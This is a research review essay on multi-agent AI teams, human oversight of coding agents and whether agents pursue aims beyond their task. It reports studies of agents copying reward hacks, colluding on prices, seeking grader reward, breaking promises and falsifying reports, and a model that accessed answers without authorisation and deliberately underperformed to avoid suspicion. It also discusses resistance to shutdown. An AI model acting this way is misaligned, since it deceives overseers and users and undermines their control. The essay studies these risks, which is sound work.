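Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes extracts from the agents' reasoning that show them catching each other's mistakes. On the third day, one agent was planning a proof that relied on a false claim about a family of functions. Another agent pointed out the mistake, and the first dropped the plan. A day later, an agent reviewed another agent's estimate that a lemma would take a few days and noticed that the lemma's proof needed a theorem already estimated to take months. People occasionally set priorities and offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

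*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second run, without Prove2Me or a human director, in which 1,000 agents received a list of 60 statements to prove, the last of which was the theorem itself. One lead agent was instructed to split up the work and assign it to the other 999. Each agent had its own sealed-off computer with no internet access. The agents claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, and submitted finished work to a common code store, where a grader checked it. They finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long as the first run's.

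That is about nine times faster than the first run, but the larger team doesn't explain all of the speedup, because the agents ran on a newer model and started with 47 results from the earlier proof as well as the list of milestones. The researchers called it a toy experiment.

All the agents in each run were copies of one general model and differed only in their instructions and the statements they worked on. This fits Drexler's picture if modularity means roles or copies, but counts against it if modularity means separately trained specialists. The most important specialist was Lean, which is ordinary software and not a trained model. Its one narrow job was to check every proof, so nobody had to trust the agents. That part of the design fits Drexler's picture, although few kinds of work have anything like Lean.

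### When a team is worth having

A team of agents usually uses more computing than a single agent, and more computing improves results by itself. A team's success therefore doesn't show that a single agent would have failed, so researchers have compared the two using the same amount of computing.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single agent with teams of agents on questions whose answers combine several facts, holding constant the amount of text that models could write while reasoning. It tested three families of models and five ways to organise a team, including a debate, a chain of agents, and a split into subtasks. The single agent did as well as the teams or better in each comparison, unless its ability to use a long text had deteriorated far enough. The paper concluded that many of the gains other researchers had credited to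 teamwork probably came from extra computing.

*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reached much the same result with a three-part team that included a planner and an executor. With the same number of calls to the model, automatic tuning raised the single agent's score by 0.097 and the team's by 0.112, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the team used two to three times as much computing, it and the single agent both scored 0.739.

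These experiments used tasks that one agent can finish alone in a reasonable time. The first Fermat proof took about six billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model outputs. At 100 tokens a second, a single agent would have needed nearly two years. It would also have had to keep track of thousands of theorems, and a single agent loses its advantage on long texts. Teams can therefore be worth their cost on big jobs even if they don't improve the quality of each step.

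The job also has to split into parts. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that teams tend to do better on work that agents can do in parallel, and can do worse when each step depends closely on the last. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's finds, though, were in places where the independent agents had not been told to look. In the parts that both searched, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both lists, so using both methods was better than choosing one.

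The researchers then had teams of up to 80 agents write a fantasy game in 12 hours, which is harder to divide because changes in one part can break another. The games were all bad, with unplayable speeds and controls that nobody could understand. Naming one agent chief executive made little difference. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of conflicting changes, most of which were abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still had a high rate of finished changes.

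A software project can still suit a team of agents if its purpose is clear enough. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, which turns source code into a form a computer can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of model use, they had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. A program can test whether a compiler builds Linux, but not whether a game is fun.

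Agents also have to deal with other people's agents. Slack now brings Claude, Devin and GitHub Copilot into the same workplace channels. This mix is closer to Drexler's varied ecosystem than a thousand copies of Claude would be. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) simulated everyday situations in which several people share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. A team leader and clear priorities helped with the shared budget, but the remedies varied by setting.

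### Copies that make the same choices

Drexler's safety argument depends on critics that differ from the systems they check, and copies of one model provide little variety. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on an early version of the game, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

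The similarity is a more serious problem when agents compete for something than it is in a short story. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity couldn't coordinate. They all flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents shared facts that favoured the wrong choice and private facts that favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A committee of critics in an open agency could fail in the same way even if none of them intended to deceive.

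### When one agent's cheat spreads

Drexler thought deliberate collusion among AI systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest experiment that seems to contradict him, with 20,111 agent sessions and six commercial models.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test, like an exam whose answer key says 2 + 2 is 5, so a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade special code to get around the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by adding a line that returned 5 for that one sum. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file that showed their teammates' programs and whether the system had accepted each one.

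Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 4% of those that saw only honest work in the file cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted. When Vaid told lone agents in one sentence that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, even though they had no example to copy.

Vaid then changed the label and kept the cheat the same. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file, 59 copied it, usually with the rejection next to it. The acceptance label therefore gave agents something like permission, but they could still see a working method in the code after it was rejected.

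Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and another 64 always submitted correct programs. The share of cheats among the rest rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheats after three rounds was 12%.

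This is not collusion in Drexler's sense. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes collusion as undesirable cooperation, and Vaid's agents weren't cooperating. Each one copied a trick to get its own program accepted, gained nothing when others did the same, and left the evidence in a file that everyone could read.

The results still weaken part of Drexler's safety argument. He relied on honest critics to expose bad answers. Vaid's reviewer exposed nearly all of them, but a third of the agents that saw the rejected cheats copied them. Exposure protected the person who would have received the bad program, but it did much less to protect the rest of the team. Warnings worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

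Other results support two of his precautions, resetting systems between problems and using a mixture of different systems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and went on to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a mixed team would have included at least one dissenter. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a company can't assume that one supplier's model will always be the honest one.

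About four-fifths of the sessions used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in a real company.

Anthropic's pricing game is a closer test of collusion. Three to eight agents sold the same product, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that agents fairly often behaved in ways that resembled collusion without being instructed to, and that safeguards on individual agents alone could not prevent it.

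These sellers were few and similar, met repeatedly and could see each other's moves. Those are almost exactly the conditions that Drexler says make collusion easy. The sellers' behaviour fits his analysis, but it doesn't test his claim that developers can prevent collusion by avoiding those conditions. Companies have practical reasons to keep those conditions. The thousand Fermat agents, for example, ran on one model and shared a database because that helped them work together. They could do without Drexler's precautions largely because Lean would reject a false proof however many agents agreed on it.

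## How much humans still approve and decide

Few jobs have a checker like Lean, so a person usually has to decide whether to trust what an agent does. That person can be involved at three levels. For the Lisbon trip, the traveller could approve every search and payment, review the finished bookings, or choose only the destination and budget. Gwern argued that slow humans are the problem, which implies that approval of each action should disappear first, because it interrupts the agent most often. Drexler expected people to keep choosing goals and strategy, and he thought they could oversee AI research without slowing it down. Checking finished work falls between these two levels, and Drexler counted it as part of guidance.

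### Approving each action

Nearly all the evidence comes from coding agents. Claude Code originally required the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best figures on how users responded, covering late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

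Growing trust explains some of this increase, but not necessarily all of it. Manual approval was the default, so some new users may not have changed the setting yet. The people who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who like working with an agent, and many who distrusted it have presumably stopped using it.

Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic defined a turn as lasting from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. It concluded that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but a user who is asked to approve every command can stop a bad one by refusing it, so part of the rise may be users interrupting where they would once have refused.

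The median turn length was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat as many new users arrived. The growth stayed smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits mattered as well as the models' abilities. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

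Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built, and a human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and only 67% for complex ones, although complex tasks would seem to need more supervision. One of Anthropic's explanations is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which is close to Gwern's argument. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications without access to any checks that customers made later.

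In August 2026 Claude Code stopped asking users for approval by default in new sessions on individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Instead, a second AI system, called a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

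Anthropic's main reason was that people had stopped reading the requests, a problem it had earlier called "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users approved 97% of the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic also reported that people used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, which is a long time to keep reading routine requests carefully.

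In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the requests gave little protection. While each tester worked on a coding exercise, the research firm running the study replaced one request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers refused 6 of the 116 it missed. Requiring the testers' approval as well as the classifier's would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

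The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose company's database is at risk. Anthropic also benefits when its agents run without interruption. Its data from real use are consistent with the test results but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

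OpenAI has made a similar change available. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* reports that the Auto-review setting in Codex lets a separate reviewer agent give final approval when an agent reaches the limit of its permissions.

The first level is eroding in programming, as the speed argument implied. Gwern had also expected human checkers to start making results worse, as they did in chess. The testers didn't make results worse, but they added almost nothing. The replacement looks more like what Drexler proposed in section 23 of his report, where AI systems monitor the actions of other AI systems, intervene when necessary, and ask for human advice when they are unsure. Claude Code now works roughly like this.

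Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is reasonable despite the experiment, because people can pay attention to one important change more easily than to hundreds of routine requests.

### Checking finished work

AI wrote a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024, half by the autumn of 2025 and later three-quarters, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review this code, but the percentages don't measure how closely. They could be reading every line or glancing at a summary.

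Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It found that some parts were becoming automated but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported Google DeepMind's figure that about 88% of code changes in its own research still needed a human to steer or contribute.

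That figure measures the share of code changes, not hours of work. It includes changes where an engineer wrote half the code and changes where the engineer only told the agent to try another approach, so AI could still have written most of the code. It covers help given during the work, not how carefully anyone inspected the result. Someone may still have requested the other 12% of changes or approved them at the end.

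Other evidence suggests that people review finished work more carefully than single commands. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is added to the shared program. Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026), a software vendor's collection of industry statistics, reports an acceptance rate of 32.7% for pull requests written by AI and 84.4% for those written by people. The AI's proposals may be worse, or people may discard them more readily because another attempt takes so little effort. Either way, reviewers who reject about two-thirds of AI pull requests are not approving them by reflex. A finished change is also easier to judge than one command from the middle of a job, because the reviewer can compare it with what the team wanted.

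Many faults still reach released software. Encore reports that 43% of AI-generated code that passes testing needs manual debugging after release. According to Scientific American, the DORA report, a study of software teams, found that teams using more AI had to withdraw or patch released code more often. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites an analysis of 28 million automated runs that build and test software. Total runs rose by 59%, but runs on the main version of the program fell by 7% for the median team. The share of successful builds dropped to 70.8%, the lowest in five years.

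None of these figures isolates the quality of human review. Hasty teams may adopt AI sooner, and a team that writes more code will have more faults even if each line is as good as before. Still, the figures are consistent with people receiving more work than they can check properly. AI-written pull requests also wait 4.6 times longer for a first review, according to Encore. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes the same problem in Boonstra's team at Google, where the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it, as Amdahl's law predicts when only the writing gets faster.

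One response is to have the agent supply evidence that it did the job. Osmani describes the usual practice in software engineering as giving the agent a bounded task with a clear definition of "done" and staying close enough to interrupt. The person then relies increasingly on evidence from the agent, such as passing tests or screenshots. This saves time, but the evidence covers only what somebody thought to ask for. For example, the agent that added up the hidden invoices could supply a real screenshot that shows the wrong total.

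Companies can also schedule human review for a more convenient time. Nuro, an Anthropic customer, has agents work overnight to improve scores on its evaluations, and engineers review the finished changes in the morning. In Drexler's terms, people provide guidance without participating, since they choose the measure and judge the result but do none of the work in between.

### Choosing goals and strategy

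Drexler gave two reasons for his forecast that senior decision makers would keep their authority. The first was that without high confidence in an AI's choices, handing over increasingly high-level decisions would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. This reason weakens as people gain confidence in the systems. The second was that an AI able to decide well can also suggest good options, which applies even if people trust the AI.

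Claude Code is a small-scale example of people choosing among options. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. Users are clearly making real choices about plans, but those plans cover how to build a piece of software, a much smaller decision than what a company should do for the next five years.

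The closest documented case of an AI company delegating its research direction is at Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, said in November that agents control part of the laboratory's computing budget. The agents decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model, manage the resources and do the work. DeepMind hasn't disclosed how much computing the agents control or which experiments they choose, so they could be making important research decisions or just adjusting settings.

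Choosing experiments is part of a research manager's job, so a system that does it goes further than writing code on request. Drexler allowed for this in section 24, where he imagined some people giving feedback to automated systems that allocate research resources, while others watched where the resources went and what the new components could do. By that standard, DeepMind's staff still guide the research as long as they decide what counts as a better model.

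It is harder to tell whether human oversight slows the research. In October Google found no significant acceleration. The following month, Kavukcuoglu said a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help researchers build their successors (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI could have improved parts of the work without greatly speeding up the whole, and an executive has reason to describe progress favourably.

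Neither statement tests Drexler's claim, which was about research that people only guide and monitor. At DeepMind, people were still helping with nearly nine in ten code changes. His claim also assumes that the people monitoring can understand what they see. Experts disagree about this, according to *When AI Builds AI* by Newman, Khan and colleagues. Some expect automated research to make AI harder to understand and control, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

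Evidence about AI-run businesses is thin. In the review he recorded in July 2026, Wiblin discussed simulated vending-machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and the real café and shop with AI managers. He considered such experiments the best available attempts to measure how well AI handles messy work. They show that people are willing to let AI run a small business as an experiment, but they can't show whether owners with their savings at stake would do the same, or whether a business that refused AI management would lose to one that accepted it.

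Some of the agents in Anthropic's sample made cryptocurrency trades for profit, which is close to Gwern's money pump. These actions averaged 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades used real money. Drexler had classed financial trading as tactical, so even real trades wouldn't contradict his forecast about strategy.

There is even less evidence about boards and governments, which don't routinely publish how they use AI advice. Outsiders would struggle to tell a minister who always takes the first option on an AI's list from one who weighs every option. People could therefore keep formal authority long after the AI had started making most of the decisions.

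### Why people are still involved

People probably still check finished work mainly because agents are unreliable. If so, DeepMind's 88% should fall as its models improve, and engineers elsewhere should inspect a smaller share of what agents produce. The decline in interventions among Anthropic's staff fits this. But human checks can also disappear before agents are reliable, if another method of checking is more reliable than people. Anthropic removed the approval requests although its agents still sometimes attempted destructive commands, because a classifier caught more of those commands than people did.

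Law and liability would keep people involved for longer. Drexler pointed out that law, regulation and institutional rules typically require human oversight of experiments on living subjects and of medical treatment, which makes oversight part of the task. These rules would still apply when a better model came out. The usage data can't show how strong this effect is, because software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions Anthropic sampled and no other field for more than a few per cent. Programmers can usually remove a check without asking a regulator, so their habits may be a poor guide to what hospitals and banks will do. But it is easier to require someone to sign off on a decision than to make them review it carefully. A doctor who had to approve hundreds of an agent's decisions a day might do no better than the testers.

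Some people may simply want to stay in charge. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu has promised humans will keep oversight of AI development. This is weak evidence of a lasting preference, because DeepMind still needs people for most of its code changes and keeping the promise requires little sacrifice. The evidence will be stronger if the company keeps people involved once they are the main cause of delay.

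The rejected plans are better evidence. Some were surely bad, but a user may also reject a sound plan because it isn't what they had in mind. A perfect travel agent would still have to ask an undecided customer whether they would prefer museums or the beach. Drexler made this point about engineering in section 26, arguing that finding out what people want is part of design, not an obstacle to it. This kind of involvement should last even if agents stop making mistakes.

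Human approval of the details of an agent's work could still become rare. People who want a say in the result don't necessarily want a say in every detail. Experienced users of Claude Code were twice as likely as new ones to let it run without approvals. A customer who now chooses between two designs for a booking page might later ask only for a profitable travel business. The customer would still choose the goal, but the agent would decide which trips to sell, what to charge and whom to hire.

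## Whether agents pursue anything beyond the task

An agent that runs a travel business for a customer makes thousands of choices that nobody specified. The customer has to worry about mistakes and badly worded instructions and, if the agent has aims beyond the job, about what it does with the money. Drexler, the simulator writers and Soares disagree more about whether agents have such aims than about anything else.

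Suppose the customer decides to close the business halfway through the summer. Drexler would expect the agent to refund the remaining bookings and stop, because its training gave it no reason to keep the business going for its own sake. If it resisted, he would look for a specific cause in its training or setup, and he would expect developers to be able to remove it. On the simulator view, the agent does what its character would do. An agent playing a conscientious manager would close the accounts, while one playing a proud manager would plead for another month, and each would show the same temperament in unrelated jobs. Soares and Yudkowsky expect resistance to become more common as agents improve, because the skills that help an agent work around a cancelled flight may also help it work around a decision to close the business. They also expect the resistance to serve an aim that neither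 the customer nor the developer chose.

A single bad episode isn't enough to choose between these views. If the agent hid the closure notice from its suppliers, the cause could be a flaw in its training, a dishonest character or a lasting aim. It is more useful to know whether such behaviour spreads to unrelated tasks, whether more training makes it more or less common, and whether it continues after the job is over.

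### Selection for usefulness

Drexler set out his current argument in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026. He thinks people expect AI to behave like an animal because every intelligent thing they have met is a product of evolution. Evolution selects whole organisms. Every ancestor of a living animal survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies everything else that animals do. AI developers instead adjust weights, compare network designs and revise training data, keeping whatever does the task better, and nothing in this process rewards a particular system for continuing to exist.

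He concludes that an AI can be highly intelligent and still have what he calls "responsive agency", meaning that it applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasant, often at the cost of their ability to survive in the wild. He worries more that systems developers select for pleasing people may give them what they appear to want in ways that damage their judgement, as social media feeds already do.

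The comparison with domestic animals is less reassuring than it sounds, because domestic animals keep some of their wild ancestors' drives. A sheepdog, for example, still guards its food. AI developers start with human writing, which is full of people who want to stay alive, get rich and defeat their rivals. Drexler accepts that a model can learn such patterns from text and reproduce them when the context calls for them, which he calls the "mimicry channel". He thinks these copied drives are less dangerous than evolved ones because they depend on the context and developers can change them.

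In a footnote, he lists other ways an AI could come to behave as if it had goals, including reinforcement learning in an environment, designs that maintain a goal over time, and companies that use AI to maximise profit. He calls all of this "contingent agency", because it results from particular choices and not from intelligence itself. On reinforcement learning, he extends the argument of section 18 of his 2019 report: training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all.

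This makes Drexler's claim hard to test, since he can attribute any drive that appears to somebody's choice. Companies also now train their leading agents by reinforcement learning in an environment, so even if the risk arises only under that kind of training, it would apply to those agents. Drexler argues that his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous, whereas he only has to show that some designs stay under control. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks safe advanced AI is impossible, but people who use the agents now on sale need to know whether those agents stay under control, and a safer design doesn't protect them unless somebody builds it.

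Selection for usefulness may also directly favour persistence, which helps in long jobs. Suppose an agent has ten hours to repair the hotel's booking program and the connection fails in the third hour. An agent that gives up scores 0, while one that has saved its notes, reconnects and continues may score 1. An agent that continues because the hotel still needs the repair would get the same score as one that would continue whatever anybody told it.

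Biologists use the Price equation to calculate how fast selection spreads a trait, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. In a simplified version, each attempt influences the next round in proportion to its reward r. The average level of a trait z then changes by

Δz = Cov(r, z) / m

where m is the average reward and Cov(r, z) is the covariance, which measures how far reward and trait rise and fall together. Suppose that in half its attempts an agent takes some precaution against interruption, and that these attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the share of attempts with the precaution rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%, in a single round. The developer never scored the precaution. It need not even have caused the successes, because it might just be common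 in attempts that were careful in other ways.

The paper's first experiment was a small simulation in which the reward depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer. The researchers then tested the equation on small language models.

The same equation also supports Drexler's view that developers can fix such problems. If they train agents on some jobs that the user cancels halfway, and give a high score for stopping cleanly, continuing after a cancellation lowers the reward and becomes less common. The result depends on how often training rewards agents for carrying on and how often for stopping. Outsiders can't check this balance for the leading agents.

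### A character chosen by training

Janus described characters that appeared and disappeared with the prompt, and Alexander thought ChatGPT's training had settled on one of them. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), surveys the evidence for a similar view of AI assistants. It recommends thinking about an assistant's psychology in human terms and adding admirable AI characters to the training data.

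Some evidence for this comes from training on harmful computer code. A model trained on such code, with no explanation of why anyone wanted it, starts to behave maliciously in general. According to *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026), this effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly request harmful code. That makes sense if training strengthens whichever character would most plausibly have written the answers. A programmer who slips a security flaw into a customer's website is probably malicious, while a lecturer who writes the same flaw because students asked for an example is doing their job. If training only strengthened a habit of writing bad code, the wording of the request should not affect how the model behaves elsewhere.

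Anthropic also identified patterns of activity inside the network that control a model's character traits, and named them persona vectors. It wanted more precise control over problems such as models flattering users or making up facts. At least some traits correspond to patterns that researchers can locate and measure, so a model's character is more than a convenient description of its text.

Training can also change a model's character for the better. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training in beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, into a model's reinforcement learning. The examples came from fields such as health, law and engineering, and tested whether the model would keep these traits under pressure. The model became more truthful, more open to correction and better on dozens of other evaluations, including tests for deception and reward hacking. It also became harder to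 steer towards bad behaviour with hostile prompts or further training.

The character theory predicts such a broad effect. But the model might also have become better at recognising what evaluators like to see, which would raise its scores on many tests at once. Evaluations alone can't easily distinguish this from an improvement in character.

It is less clear that a character survives further reinforcement learning. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, 60 times. The model marked each of its answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and that mark became the reward. The runs all used the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, but they produced very different models. One expressed universal love, another was loyal to the Party, and another praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10". Before this training,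 the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but one of the trained versions called itself the Guardian Angel of China.

Zhong described this as a toy project, and no company would train a product with such an aimless reward. One of the final models produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, but the models' answers were largely consistent with each other, which suggests that many had acquired a new character rather than a set of unrelated habits. The experiment therefore supports the idea that training selects characters, but not the idea that the character chosen by developers will last.

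*The Persona Selection Model* allows for this problem, and *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* offers an explanation for it. Different motives can lead to the same action, so rewarding the action does little to determine the motive. One agent might fix the booking program because a helpful engineer would, and another because the fix earns a high score. Both get the same reward, so an agent that starts with the first motive could gradually lose it without any change in the quality of its work.

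### Working for the grader

A reward-seeker is an AI that works out what its grader will reward and acts accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward through an action its designers did not intend. In a well-known example of hacking, a boat in a video game spun in circles to collect points. The boat had no concept of a reward, so it can't have been reasoning about one. A coding agent can seek reward without hacking. It might consider faking its test results, decide against it because a grader would probably notice, and produce work that looks perfect.

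Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a sincere agent behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used another AI to generate thousands of documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. One set described an automatic grader that preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users who preferred single ones. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on this set and another copy on a set with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If the first copy used double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap of 50 percentage points would show that the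 grader's preference mattered more than the users'.

The researchers chose a trivial detail, quotation marks, because neither option is better. They put the preferences in training documents because a model given them in its instructions might treat them as false or as part of a test. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, not how AI systems behaved, so that the model could not just imitate an example.

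The two preferences had to conflict because models tended to assume that everyone agreed. In an early trial, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and told it, through documents, that European law required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. The researchers also checked the finished method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. In most cases the method correctly identified the party each model had been trained to please, but on three of the four tests the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader.

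They then applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the model favored the grader more strongly at later stages than at earlier ones, whether the conflict was with the users, the leadership or the law. Results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and the researchers could not identify why.

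The first experiment used quotation marks, which are harmless, so the researchers repeated it with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish the programming task only by breaking that promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

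| Stage of the o3 run | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished changed very little. Learning that the grader wanted honesty, however, made the model keep its promise nine times out of ten. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

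Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader by 33 percentage points on one feature of coding style, and a version trained to cheat favoured it by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Training a model to cheat seems to make it more responsive to its grader in general, but the size of the effect varies widely.

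The o3 models received no reward for their answers in these tests, but they still behaved according to what they had learned about the grader. An agent can therefore work for a score after training has ended, which is good evidence against using Drexler's distinction between the training system and the trained agent to dismiss the possibility of reward-seeking.

The results are also some evidence against the idea that an assistant keeps its character when dropping it would earn a higher score, because the late model's honesty depended heavily on what the grader rewarded. But the run had included no safety training, so nobody had yet tried to give this model an honest character. Repeating the experiment on the finished products would be a fairer test.

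Models closer to release show signs of the problem. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In another case, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Neither example shows how often a released model behaves like this.

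One attempt to repeat the main result has failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers. Olmo might have had too little reinforcement learning to develop the tendency, or something particular to o3's training might have caused the tendency in o3.

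### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

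Training on more kinds of task favours the general strategy of working out what would score well over tricks that work on only one kind. Suppose a developer trains a model for 10,000 steps, split equally among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be practised on 1,000 steps if there are 10 kinds, but on only 10 steps if there are 1,000. The general strategy can be practised on all 10,000 steps in both cases. This advantage depends on what the model learns in one environment carrying over to the others.

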